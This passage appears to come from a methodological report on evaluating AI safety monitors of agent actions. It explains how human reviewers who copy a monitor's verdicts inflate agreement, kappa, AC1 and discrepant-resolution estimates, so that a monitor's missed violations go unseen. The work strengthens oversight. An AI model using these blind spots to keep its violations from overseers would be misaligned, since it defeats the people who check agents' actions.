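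Copying has the opposite effect. Both judges flag the same number of actions in this example, so at copying rate *c* a share *c* of the reviewer's flags are copies, all of which the monitor raised too. The monitor raised 39.3% of the rest. Hence

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = c + (1-c)\times 0.393.$$

| Copying rate | Apparent sensitivity (true value 80%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3% |
| 30% | 57.5% |
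| 60% | 75.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 93.9% |

At 67% copying, the two biases cancel and the apparent sensitivity is correct. The same reasoning gives an apparent specificity of *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.942, which equals the true 95% only at 14% copying, so no copying rate makes both figures correct. At 60%, the organisation would understate the monitor's sensitivity by about four points and overstate its specificity by nearly three.

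The same pattern can occur without copying. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, errors in the reference standard that are independent of the classifier's errors commonly make accuracy look too low, while strongly shared errors make it look too high. Moderately shared errors can bias it in either direction. So an evaluator who knows only that the reviewer is imperfect and saw the AI's answer can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

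### Which assumptions narrow the range

If the log is consistent with many values of the unknown quantity, an analyst can state some assumptions and report every value compatible with both the assumptions and the log. Econometricians call this partial identification.

Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 that its makers had evaluated against laboratory PCR tests. The antigen test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. But PCR misses infections too, often because the swab touches a spot with no virus, which would make the antigen test miss them as well. If PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, then the antigen test found 84.6% of that 90%, or 76.1% of all infections. It therefore missed at most 23.9%, which would be the rate if it found none of the infections that PCR missed. Few people tested positive on the antigen test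 alone, so it missed at least 20%, which is still more than the apparent rate of 15.4%.

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) studied how to estimate prevalence, the share of items that are positive, when several language models label the same items and their errors may be linked in any way. They proved that without further assumptions the prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%. The models could have produced any observed pattern of answers independently of the truth, in which case the answers carry no information about how many items are positive.

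It doesn't help to assume that positive items attract at least as many positive answers as negative items do. That sounds like a minimal claim of competence, but "at least as many" permits "exactly as many", and the range stays at 0% to 100%. What does help is a minimum level of accuracy, established on other cases with known answers. If a judge flags a share *w* of all items, with sensitivity of at least *a* and specificity of at least *b*, the prevalence π satisfies

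$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \pi \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}.$$

The monitor flags 8.75% of actions. If outside tests had established that its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 95%, the prevalence of violations would have to be between 3.9% and 10.9%, or 7,895 to 21,875 violations. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than it would be without the tests.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 texts that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled as toxic or not, treating experts' rulings as the truth. GPT-4's answers and error rates put the share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the true share was 65%. Adding the other two models' answers didn't narrow the range. All three models cleared 14.2% of the toxic texts, but if they had erred independently at the same individual rates, they would all have cleared only about 4.5%. Even when all three cleared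 a text, it was toxic more than a quarter of the time.

To determine the monitor's accuracy, the analyst needs to know the reviewer's error rates as well as the prevalence. Suppose the copying reviewer is known to have exactly 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The reviewer's 17,500 flags must then consist of 8,000 violations and 9,500 harmless actions. The monitor and the reviewer both flag 13,250 actions, of which at most 9,500 can be harmless, so the monitor caught at least 3,750 violations. It may have caught all 10,000. Under Obradović's method, the monitor's sensitivity can therefore be anything from 37.5% to 100%.

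Obradović suggests tightening this range by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when one judge errs, the other has more likely than not made the same error. This is plausible for a reviewer who copies the monitor. Under this assumption, the monitor caught at most half of the 2,000 violations that the reviewer missed, so the upper limit falls from 100% to 90%.

Most correction methods also assume that errors are conditionally independent. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, found seven correction methods for a reference with known error rates, and only the one by Emerson and colleagues gave a range instead of a single value. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three methods that recover the new test's sensitivity and specificity exactly if errors are conditionally independent. The calculation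 gives the correct sensitivity of 80% with the blind reviewer's log, but an impossible 165% with the copying reviewer's log.

An impossible result is at least a useful warning that the assumptions behind it may be wrong. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of an AI that looks for strokes on head scans, recalculated the AI's accuracy under 50,000 combinations of assumed error rates for the radiologists who set the reference standard. To check the assumptions, the researchers discarded combinations that implied negative counts and reported how many remained. A possible result is weaker evidence that the assumptions are right, because wrong assumptions can also produce plausible numbers.

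Hiding the monitor's output from the reviewer helps mostly because it makes it more plausible that their errors are independent. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to about 89%, even if the analyst knew the blind reviewer's error rates.

An organisation that corrects for copying with a rate taken from someone else's experiment may get the wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and even a small error in the rate can change the result a lot. Suppose errors are independent apart from the copying, and the analyst knows the reviewer's unaided accuracy. With the correct copying rate of 60%, the analyst would calculate a sensitivity of 80% for the monitor. With a rate of 55% the result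 would be 96%, and with 65% it would be 60%.

We also need an estimate of the reviewer's error rates. Obradović acknowledges that this seems circular, since every reference test needs another reference test to check it, but replies that the usual practice of assuming a perfect reference is at least as demanding. Clinicians also learn about a test from autopsies, biopsies and how patients respond to treatment. That reply works for PCR, whose error rate is the same whichever antigen test is being evaluated. But an influenced reviewer copies the AI's mistakes, so the reviewer's error rate depends on the AI, and a rate measured with one monitor may not hold for another.

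### Does a conscientious expert's approval count?

When a senior engineer reads an agent's full log, thinks about it and then approves the monitor's verdict, the approval is often evidence that the verdict is correct. The likelihood ratio accounts for this, because an approval is stronger evidence if the reviewer would have caught an error. But skill and effort don't guarantee that the reviewer would have caught one. The reviewer of the random monitor has perfect judgment and still lets most violations through. An expert can also work hard but look in the wrong place because the monitor's verdict suggested where to look.

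Experts who don't copy the AI may still reason from the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models evidence as a collection of cues and defines the overlap λ as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the human and the AI hold equally strong evidence, the model implies that their combined evidence is 2/(1 + λ) times as strong as either's alone. That is twice as strong with no overlap and 1.33 times as strong with half the cues in common. With complete overlap, the second judge adds nothing. An engineer who looks for the same warning signs in the same log as the monitor may be close to complete overlap, but one who phones the customer to ask whether they authorised the action is not.

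The same study also has evidence in the expert's favour. In it, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone did better than people working with it. So we can't assume that reviewers defer too much. But these people were answering questions with an assistant, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of finished verdicts a day may behave differently.

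An expert who is independent of the AI can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, distinguishes between a reference standard's independence, its accuracy, and whether it measures the right thing. A dentist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the plain X-ray is independent of an AI that reads the X-ray, but such scans detect only about 90% of the disease found in tissue samples.

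To know how strongly an expert's approval suggests that an AI's answer is correct, we would need to know α, the share of the AI's wrong answers that this expert approves. We would have to measure α on the kinds of mistakes this AI makes, with the expert under the usual workload and able to see the AI's answer. Testing the expert's unaided skill isn't enough, because seeing a wrong answer can affect the expert's judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases who saw an AI's wrong recommendations tended to get fewer of those cases right than reviewers who hadn't seen them. We would also need *s*, because if two experts approve the same share of wrong answers, approval from the one who rejects more of the correct answers is weaker evidence.

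An evaluator who knows both *s* and α can estimate the AI's accuracy from many approvals, even if each one is weak evidence. The formula given earlier, θ = (r − α)/(s − α), converts the approval rate *r* into the AI's accuracy θ. In the running example, it gives the correct 94.25% for both the blind reviewer and the copying one. But copying shrinks the gap between *s* and α from 87 points to 35, so errors in measuring them affect the result more. If the evaluator's estimate of *s* is one percentage point too low, the calculated accuracy is 1.1 points too high with the blind reviewer and 2.8 points too high with the copying one.

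## Chance-corrected agreement and the kappa paradoxes

Because violations are rare, the 95.75% agreement rate on the dashboard would be a weak measure even without copying. Two judges who each flagged 8.75% of the actions at random would still agree 84% of the time. Researchers usually respond by reporting a statistic that discounts this chance agreement, most often Cohen's kappa. Statisticians have argued for decades about how well kappa handles rare positives, but neither kappa nor the alternatives they have proposed correct for copying.

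### What kappa measures

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. Suppose two judges agree on a share $p_o$ of cases, and the first flags a share $p_1$ of all cases and the second a share $p_2$. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both flag a share $p_1p_2$ and both clear a share $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The agreement to expect from unrelated judges is therefore

$$p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

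Kappa is the agreement above this level, divided by the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = 1-\frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e}.$$

It is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as unrelated judges would, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the second form of the equation, the fraction is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from unrelated judges.

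The monitor and the blind reviewer each flag 8.75% of actions, so $p_e$, the agreement expected if their verdicts were unrelated, is 0.0875² + 0.9125², or 0.8403. They agree on 89.38% of actions, which sounds high but is only about a third of the way from $p_e$ to complete agreement. Kappa is therefore 0.0535/0.1597, or about .33.

Kappa measures how much more two judges agree than they would if their verdicts were independent, given how often each of them flags a case. The formula doesn't take into account which verdicts are correct.

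Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, rearranged the equation to show what kappa assumes about guessing:

$$p_o = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,p_e.$$

On this reading, the judges agree systematically on a share κ of the cases and guess independently on the rest. The reading is exact only if guesses are positive as often as systematic verdicts are. In one of her examples, a rater is systematic on 70% of items, and two-sevenths of those verdicts are positive. Kappa is .70 if two-sevenths of the rater's guesses are also positive. It is .67 if the rater guesses by tossing a coin, and .78 if the rater guesses by rolling a die and answering "positive" only on a six.

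She also analyzed real data from a pathologist who examined 70 prostate biopsies three times each. With three ratings per biopsy, she could estimate how often guesses were positive instead of assuming it. She estimated the systematic share at .65, compared with a kappa of .79. The .65 estimate is imprecise, but a model with kappa's assumption fitted the data significantly worse than one without it.

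### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two apparent paradoxes of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala recalculated the standard examples, of 100 cases each, in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014).

| Pair of judges | Both flag | First only | Second only | Both clear | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | .70 |
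| B | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | .32 |
| C | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | .13 |
| D | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | .26 |

Pairs A and B show the first paradox, in which the same agreement rate gives very different kappas. The judges in A each flag about half of the cases, so two judges flagging independently at those rates would agree 50% of the time. The judges in B flag 90% and 85%, so independent judges would agree 78% of the time. The judges in B agreed 7 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 22.

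The second paradox is that kappa is higher for D than for C, even though D's judges differ more in how often they flag cases. The judges in C flag 60% and 70% of cases, and those in D flag 60% and 30%. Similar flagging rates raise the expected agreement (54% for C, 46% for D), which lowers kappa. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that this is a general property of kappa.

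A formula from Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993), which Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, uses to explain both paradoxes, needs two more quantities. The prevalence index PI is the share of cases that both judges flag minus the share that both clear. The bias index BI is the share that only the first flags minus the share that only the second flags. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{(2p_o-1)-PI^2+BI^2}{1-PI^2+BI^2}.$$

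If the judges' agreement rate stays fixed below 100%, kappa falls as more of the verdicts they agree on fall into one category, and rises as their flagging rates move apart.

The second effect makes more sense when agreement is compared with the maximum possible. The judges in D flagged 60% and 30% of cases, so they could agree on at most 70%, and they agreed on 60%. The judges in C also agreed on 60% but could have agreed on 90%. D's higher kappa partly reflects how well its judges matched cases despite using different thresholds. An organisation that wants its reviewers to use the same threshold has no reason to count this in D's favour.

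### Three alternatives

Byrt and colleagues proposed a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or adjusted kappa for short. It sets both indices to zero in the formula above, which leaves

$$\text{adjusted kappa} = 2p_o-1.$$

This rescales the agreement rate so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. Pairs A and B both score .70 because each pair agrees 85% of the time.

The statistician Kilem Gwet took a different approach with a coefficient called AC1. In Gwet, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, the derivation starts from judges who either know the right answer or toss a coin. Agreement by chance requires at least one toss, and when there is one, the judges agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often judges toss coins, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two flagging rates. This is 1 when the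 judges flag half of the cases and 0 when they flag all or none. Half of it is the chance agreement, so

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o-2\pi(1-\pi)}{1-2\pi(1-\pi)} = \frac{(2p_o-1)+PI^2}{1+PI^2}.$$

In the second form, which Xie derives, kappa subtracts the square of the prevalence index, adjusted kappa leaves it out, and AC1 adds it. Lopsided verdicts therefore lower kappa and raise AC1.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to give up on a single number and report agreement on positives and on negatives separately. With *a* cases that both judges flag, *d* that both clear, and *b* and *c* that only one of them flags,

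$$p_{pos}=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad p_{neg}=\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}.$$

Positive agreement has the same formula as the F1 score, except that neither judge counts as the truth.

| Pair of judges | Kappa | Adjusted kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .70 | .70 | .70 | .84 | .86 |
| B | .32 | .70 | .81 | .91 | .40 |
| C | .13 | .20 | .27 | .69 | .43 |
| D | .26 | .20 | .21 | .56 | .64 |

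Pair B has a much lower kappa than pair A but a higher AC1. This is because, as the last two columns show, the judges in B mostly agree on which cases to flag but agree poorly on which to clear. Whether B is better or worse than A depends on which kind of agreement matters more.

### Is a low kappa at extreme prevalence a fault?

If two judges each have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent given the truth, they agree on 90.5% of cases no matter how common positives are. Kappa and AC1, however, both change with prevalence.

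| Prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one judge's flags that the other also raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | .81 | .81 | 90.5% |
| 5% | 90.5% | .45 | .89 | 50.0% |
| 1% | 90.5% | .14 | .89 | 19.5% |

Kappa's critics are right that the same two judges are equally skilled in every row, so a statistic that ranges from .81 to .14 across the rows can't measure their skill. They are also right that comparing kappas from samples with different prevalence is misleading.

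The defenders reply that how well judges separate cases depends on the cases as well as the judges. The last column supports them. At 1% prevalence, most flags are false alarms, and when one judge raises a flag, the other usually doesn't. Xie reports that Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda (2004) argue that a kappa of zero means either that the judges can't tell the cases apart or that the cases hardly differ, and that this isn't a flaw in the statistic. Xie finds this unconvincing, because when two qualified people agree on 90% of cases, we would expect their ratings to be somewhat reliable.

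In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, yet kappa was .04. AC1 was .88, and Zec and colleagues concluded that AC1 might always be the better choice. But one evaluator found no community trials, another found four and the third found six. Since all three agreed on 48 trials, the second and third evaluators can have had only one community trial in common. Kappa was close to zero because the evaluators agreed that community trials were rare but not on which trials those were.

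Gwet's example has 125 people, of whom both raters classified 118 as positive. One rater called two of the others negative, and the second rater called the remaining five negative. Kappa is −.02 and AC1 is .94. Gwet expects raters like these to be highly reliable, and they may be, but the counts are no evidence that either can recognise a negative when the other does.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, trace AC1's high values to its formula. The quantity 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two unrelated judges with the same flagging rate *disagree*, which is small when positives are rare. AC1 therefore subtracts very little when unrelated judges agree most. The two judges who flag 8.75% of actions at random have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of .81. On Landis and Koch's popular scale for kappa, .81 counts as "almost perfect", but Vach and Gerke argue that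 nobody should apply that scale to AC1. In their example, two judges each flag 90% of cases and disagree as much as those rates allow. They still agree on 80% of cases, which gives an AC1 of .76 and a kappa of −.11.

Comparing the indices on more tables has not settled the dispute. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, calculated eleven measures for all 1,028,789 possible tables with up to 68 cases, and concluded that AC1 and an index called G were best. They had chosen G, which is the same as adjusted kappa for two categories, as their benchmark. Shankar and Bangdiwala preferred the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala had devised, partly because it stays close to the raw agreement rate. Each comparison assumes a view of how a good index should behave, which is what the two sides disagree about. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that no one observes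 the expected agreement. Each index calculates it from a different model of how judges would answer by chance.

The choice of agreement statistic matters in current work on AI. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to compare language models that screen research papers, because few of the papers are relevant. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because labels in safety tests are often lopsided. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), pairs of annotators checked samples from each stage of a pipeline for studying AI harms and judged most items correct. In some samples, one annotator gave every item the same label, so kappa was 0.000 while AC1 stayed high.

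The researchers attribute that zero to the prevalence paradox. But kappa is always zero when one judge gives every case the same rating, which is useful for overseers to know. A reviewer who correctly approves everything leaves the same record as one who approves everything without reading it. For a monitor of rare violations, a low kappa can signal a problem that a high AC1 would hide, and positive agreement is easier to interpret than either.

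### Why none of these indices removes copying

In the running example, the reviewer who copies 60% of the monitor's verdicts scores higher on every index than the blind reviewer.

| | Blind reviewer | Reviewer copies in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89.4% | 95.75% |
| Kappa | .33 | .73 |
| Adjusted kappa | .79 | .92 |
| AC1 | .87 | .95 |
| Positive agreement | .39 | .76 |
| Negative agreement | .94 | .98 |
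| Monitor's accuracy | 94.25% | 94.25% |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 94.25% | 94.25% |

On Landis and Koch's scale, kappa has gone from "fair" to "substantial", although neither judge has become any more accurate.

All five indices rise for the same reason. Each equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by some baseline, and the baseline depends at most on how often the two judges flag. For kappa it is the disagreement to expect from unrelated judges, and for adjusted kappa it is always one half. Both judges in the example flag 8.75% of actions whether or not the reviewer copies, so the baselines stay put while copying removes 60% of the disagreements. If $I_0$ is the value of any of these indices with a blind reviewer, its value at copying rate *c* is

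$$I_c = I_0 + c\,(1-I_0).$$

Every index moves 60% of the way from its blind value to 1. For kappa, .33 + 0.6 × .67 gives .73.

A chance correction removes the agreement that two judges would reach if their verdicts were unrelated. It doesn't remove agreement that comes from the human copying the monitor's verdict, because a copied verdict depends entirely on the monitor's. In Guggenmoos-Holzmann's version of the equation, copied cases count as part of the systematic agreement that kappa is supposed to measure.

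The extreme case is an AI that flags cases at random. The reviewer always agrees with it on the cases where they copy its answer, and agrees only by chance on the rest. If the reviewer would flag the same share of cases unaided as the AI does, kappa equals the copying rate. For the random monitor described earlier, the copying rate is 73.4% and kappa is .734. If the two shares differ, kappa can be higher or lower than the copying rate, but all of the agreement beyond chance still comes from copying.

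AC1 doesn't handle this any better, because Gwet's model treats a verdict as either correct or a 50/50 guess, and a mistake that the reviewer copied from the monitor is neither. Reporting several indices together, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) does when comparing a model's predictions with human decisions, helps readers judge the effect of rare positives. It wouldn't reveal the monitor's influence on the reviewer, because copying would raise all the indices.

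Statisticians know that kappa depends on independence. *Analysis of agreement between measures of subjective cognitive impairment and probable dementia* lists "non-independence of ratings" with prevalence and bias among the factors that affect kappa's size. Common adjustments deal with prevalence and bias, which an analyst can calculate from the four counts. The analyst can't calculate non-independence this way, because the same counts fit many copying rates.

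A blind comparison group supplies what is missing. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$c = \frac{\kappa_c-\kappa_0}{1-\kappa_0}.$$

For the policy specialists that Choi and colleagues studied, kappa rose from .439 in the unaided condition to .715 in the aided one. That rise corresponds to a copying rate of about 49%, if the specialists assigned topics about as often in both conditions. This is a rough estimate from only four people. Without the unaided condition, however, the .715 would have looked like good chance-corrected evidence that GPT-4 and the experts identified the same topics in the text.

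### Comparing blind judges with one another

Kappa and its relatives are useful when neither judge has seen the other's answer or the AI's. An organisation can give the same random sample of actions to two blind reviewers and calculate how far they agree beyond chance. A low value suggests that the rules are vague or the cases hard, and that a single reviewer's verdict is a poor reference standard. A high value shows that the reviewers apply the rules consistently, though they may still be wrong. Pairs of reviewers can be compared fairly only if every pair judges the same cases, or at least cases with the same prevalence. The organisation should report the four counts alongside whichever index it uses.

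Two blind reviewers like the one in the running example would have a kappa of .33 with each other if their errors were independent. Their positive agreement would be .39, so each would clear most of the actions the other flagged. Readers could not infer this low agreement from the dashboard's kappa of .73.

The comparison can also show that the monitor's verdicts influenced a reviewer. When two interchangeable reviewers judge the same case blind and disagree, the cause is inconsistency in their own judgments, which limits how closely either can match anyone else. If the verdicts are connected only through the case itself, a reviewer's kappa with any monitor, even a perfect one, can't exceed the square root of the kappa between two such reviewers. This limit holds even if some cases are hard for everybody. In the example, it is √.33, or about .58. The reviewer's kappa with the monitor is higher,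 at .73, so seeing the monitor's verdicts must have affected the reviewer's answers.

This test can miss a good deal of copying. Without any influence, the monitor and the reviewer would have a kappa of .33, so the copying rate would have to exceed 37% before their kappa passed .58. The test also doesn't show whether the influence made the reviewer's verdicts better or worse.

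## Sending only the disagreements to an expert

Comparing two judges can't show which is right, but an expert may be able to. Suppose the organisation employs an expert who can reconstruct exactly what an agent did and never misjudges a case. Investigating 200,000 actions would take far too long, so the organisation sends the expert only the cases where the monitor and the reviewer disagree. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis, and its simplest form has four steps.

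1. Both judges give a verdict on every case.
2. The expert (the "resolver") decides who was right in each discordant case.
3. The analyst replaces the reviewer's verdict with the expert's where the two conflict, and leaves the concordant cases as they are.
4. The analyst calculates the AI's sensitivity and specificity against the revised verdicts.

This method saves the expert a lot of work. With the blind reviewer, the expert investigates only 21,250 cases, and in each of them at least one judge must be wrong. In the other 178,750, the expert would nearly always confirm what both judges already thought. The problem is the third step, which treats every agreement as correct although nobody has checked any of them.

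### A remedy for a poor chlamydia test

The method became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories used it to evaluate tests that detect chlamydia by amplifying the bacterium's DNA. The established test was cell culture, which misses many infections because it needs live bacteria. When culture was the reference standard, an infection that only the DNA test found counted as a false positive. Laboratories therefore ran further tests on specimens that were positive on the DNA test but negative in culture, reclassified the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculated the DNA test's accuracy.

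Researchers had good reason to want to correct for mistakes in the reference test. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case in which such mistakes make a sensitivity of 98% look like 67.1%.

The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996, and William Miller followed in 1998 with a paper subtitled "When Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right". *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) summarises the critics' two main complaints: the method makes tests look better than they are in most situations, and it is unscientific because the new test's own result helps to decide what counts as the truth. Lipman and Astles calculated in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the bias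 is usually in the test's favour. Laboratories kept using the method, and in 2001 Alexander McAdam complained that it was "still at large".

Green, Black and Johnson partly defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998). They found that, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, it leaves only a small bias in the estimate of the DNA test's specificity, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. The sensitivity estimate is less reliable and depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower.

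A hypothetical example shows why so small a difference matters. Suppose 10,000 people take both tests and 500 of them are infected. Culture detects 70% of the infections. The DNA test detects 90% and correctly gives a negative result for 99% of uninfected people. The two tests err independently, and the laboratory has a third test, which is always right, for specimens that are positive on the DNA test and negative in culture.

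| DNA test | Truth | Scored against culture | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity, if culture never gives a false positive | 90% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity, if culture gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people | 90% | 71.0% | 77.8% |

Specificity recovers because 135 real infections no longer count as the DNA test's false positives. In the second row, sensitivity is slightly too high because both tests miss 15 infections and nobody looks for them. In the third row, 95 healthy people test positive in culture. The DNA test is correctly negative for 94 of them, but each counts as an infection it missed. The laboratory never discovers this because it rechecks only specimens positive for DNA. If it also rechecked those positive only in culture, as in the four steps above, the sensitivity estimate would return to 92.8%.

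Discrepant analysis is biased, as its critics said, but it may still be better than leaving the disagreements unresolved. Hawkins and colleagues point out that resolving the disagreements always raises the estimates, and that either the original or the resolved figure may be closer to the truth. Subtil and colleagues compared several methods for use without a perfect reference test, and were surprised to find that discrepant analysis performed best in some scenarios.

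### The FDA's 220 patients

The dispute reached the FDA, which convened four of its advisory panels in February 1998 to discuss discrepant results, among other things. In the guidance that followed in 2007, the FDA called discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". It supported this with the example of the 220 people described earlier, for whom the reference standard gives the true condition.

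| New test | Older method | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, and both are wrong about seven of them: the six missed cases already mentioned and one healthy person who tests positive on both.

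An investigator who resolved only the disagreements would apply the reference standard to the nine people in the middle two rows. It would agree with the new test for eight of them and with the older method for one. The investigator would then correct the older method's eight mistakes and recalculate.

| New test | Against the older method | After resolving disagreements | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
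| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Overall | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

The sensitivity estimate moved further from the truth even though the resolver made no mistakes. The new test was wrong about eight people, but seven of those errors were among the agreements, which the resolver never checked, so the investigator concludes that the test made only one error.

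Overall agreement can't fall under this procedure, because the expert's review can only turn disagreements into agreements. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise it. An increase from 95.9% to 99.5% is therefore not evidence that the expert made the estimate more accurate.

The guidance sets two conditions for unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The resolver must be a reference standard, and the investigator must also resolve at least some of the concordant cases. The second table's middle column shows the result of meeting only the first condition. According to the guidance, if the resolver is another imperfect test, its results provide little or no usable information about the new test's performance.

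Practice still varies. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* compares two DNA-amplification tests in Chinese hospitals. The researchers settled the disagreements, including 11 among the urine samples, by DNA sequencing and reported a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution". Both tests detect the same kind of evidence, so both may well have missed some of the same infections. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, warns that studies favouring vaginal swabs may have overestimated accuracy for this reason. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, by contrast, the researchers investigated the disagreements with further tests and reported the results, but left the original performance figures unchanged.

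### What copying adds

Copying makes the problem bigger, because it turns disagreements that the expert would have examined into agreements that the expert never sees.

The reviewer in the running example makes 11,500 mistakes whether or not they copy. Copying only changes where the mistakes are.

| Reviewer's mistake | Blind reviewer | Reviewer copies in 60% of cases | Does the expert see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
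| Clears a violation that the monitor flags | 1,600 | 640 | Yes |
| Flags a harmless action that the monitor clears | 9,025 | 3,610 | Yes |
| Clears a violation that the monitor also clears | 400 | 1,360 | No |
| Flags a harmless action that the monitor also flags | 475 | 5,890 | No |

The last two rows are also the monitor's mistakes. The monitor makes 11,500 mistakes, and the expert never sees 875 of them (7.6%) when the reviewer is blind and 7,250 (63.0%) when the reviewer copies. These percentages equal the values of α found earlier because the errors the expert never sees are exactly the ones the reviewer accepted.

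Both kinds of hidden error raise the monitor's apparent sensitivity. The 5,890 harmless actions that both judges flagged count as violations caught, and the 1,360 violations that both cleared disappear from the monitor's misses. With a flawless expert, the calculation is

$$\frac{8{,}000+5{,}890}{(8{,}000+5{,}890)+(2{,}000-1{,}360)}=\frac{13{,}890}{14{,}530}=95.6\%.$$

The true figure is 80%. The table below repeats the calculation for other copying rates, with the same flawless expert each time.

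| Copying rate | Cases the expert examines | Sensitivity before resolving | Sensitivity after resolving | Specificity after resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21,250 | 39.3% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| 30% | 14,875 | 57.5% | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| 60% | 8,500 | 75.7% | 95.6% | 98.1% |
| 90% | 2,125 | 93.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Truth | | 80% | 80% | 95% |

With a blind reviewer, discrepant resolution greatly improves the estimates. Estimated sensitivity goes from 41 points too low to four points too high, and specificity is almost exactly right. At a 60% copying rate, the reviewer's raw verdicts put sensitivity about four points too low, and resolving the disagreements puts it nearly 16 points too high. Once the copying rate passes about 45%, discrepant resolution makes the sensitivity estimate less accurate.

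An organisation looking at these figures could easily mistake more copying by reviewers for an improvement in the monitor, because both leave the expert fewer cases to investigate and raise the monitor's scores. At a copying rate of 100%, the expert would have no cases to investigate and the monitor would score 100% on both measures.

At 60% copying, the two judges are right in 96.2% of the cases where they agree. But there are 191,500 agreements and only 8,500 disagreements, so the small share of wrong agreements contains more of the monitor's mistakes than the expert finds among the disagreements. The copying reviewer's approval of a flag is also much weaker evidence than the 96.2% average would suggest, because 44% of the actions that both judges flagged are harmless. The expert would have easily noticed this problem by checking 100 of those agreed flags at random.

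If the judges' errors are independent, an analyst can estimate the mistakes they share from the mistakes that only one of them makes. Among violations, the number that both judges flag times the number that both clear must then equal the number that only the monitor flags times the number that only the reviewer flags. A similar equation holds for harmless actions. The expert has supplied the counts for the disagreements, and the log contains the total number of cases that both judges flagged and the total that both cleared, so the analyst can solve for the rest. For the blind reviewer, this recovers the 400 shared misses and 475 shared false flags exactly.

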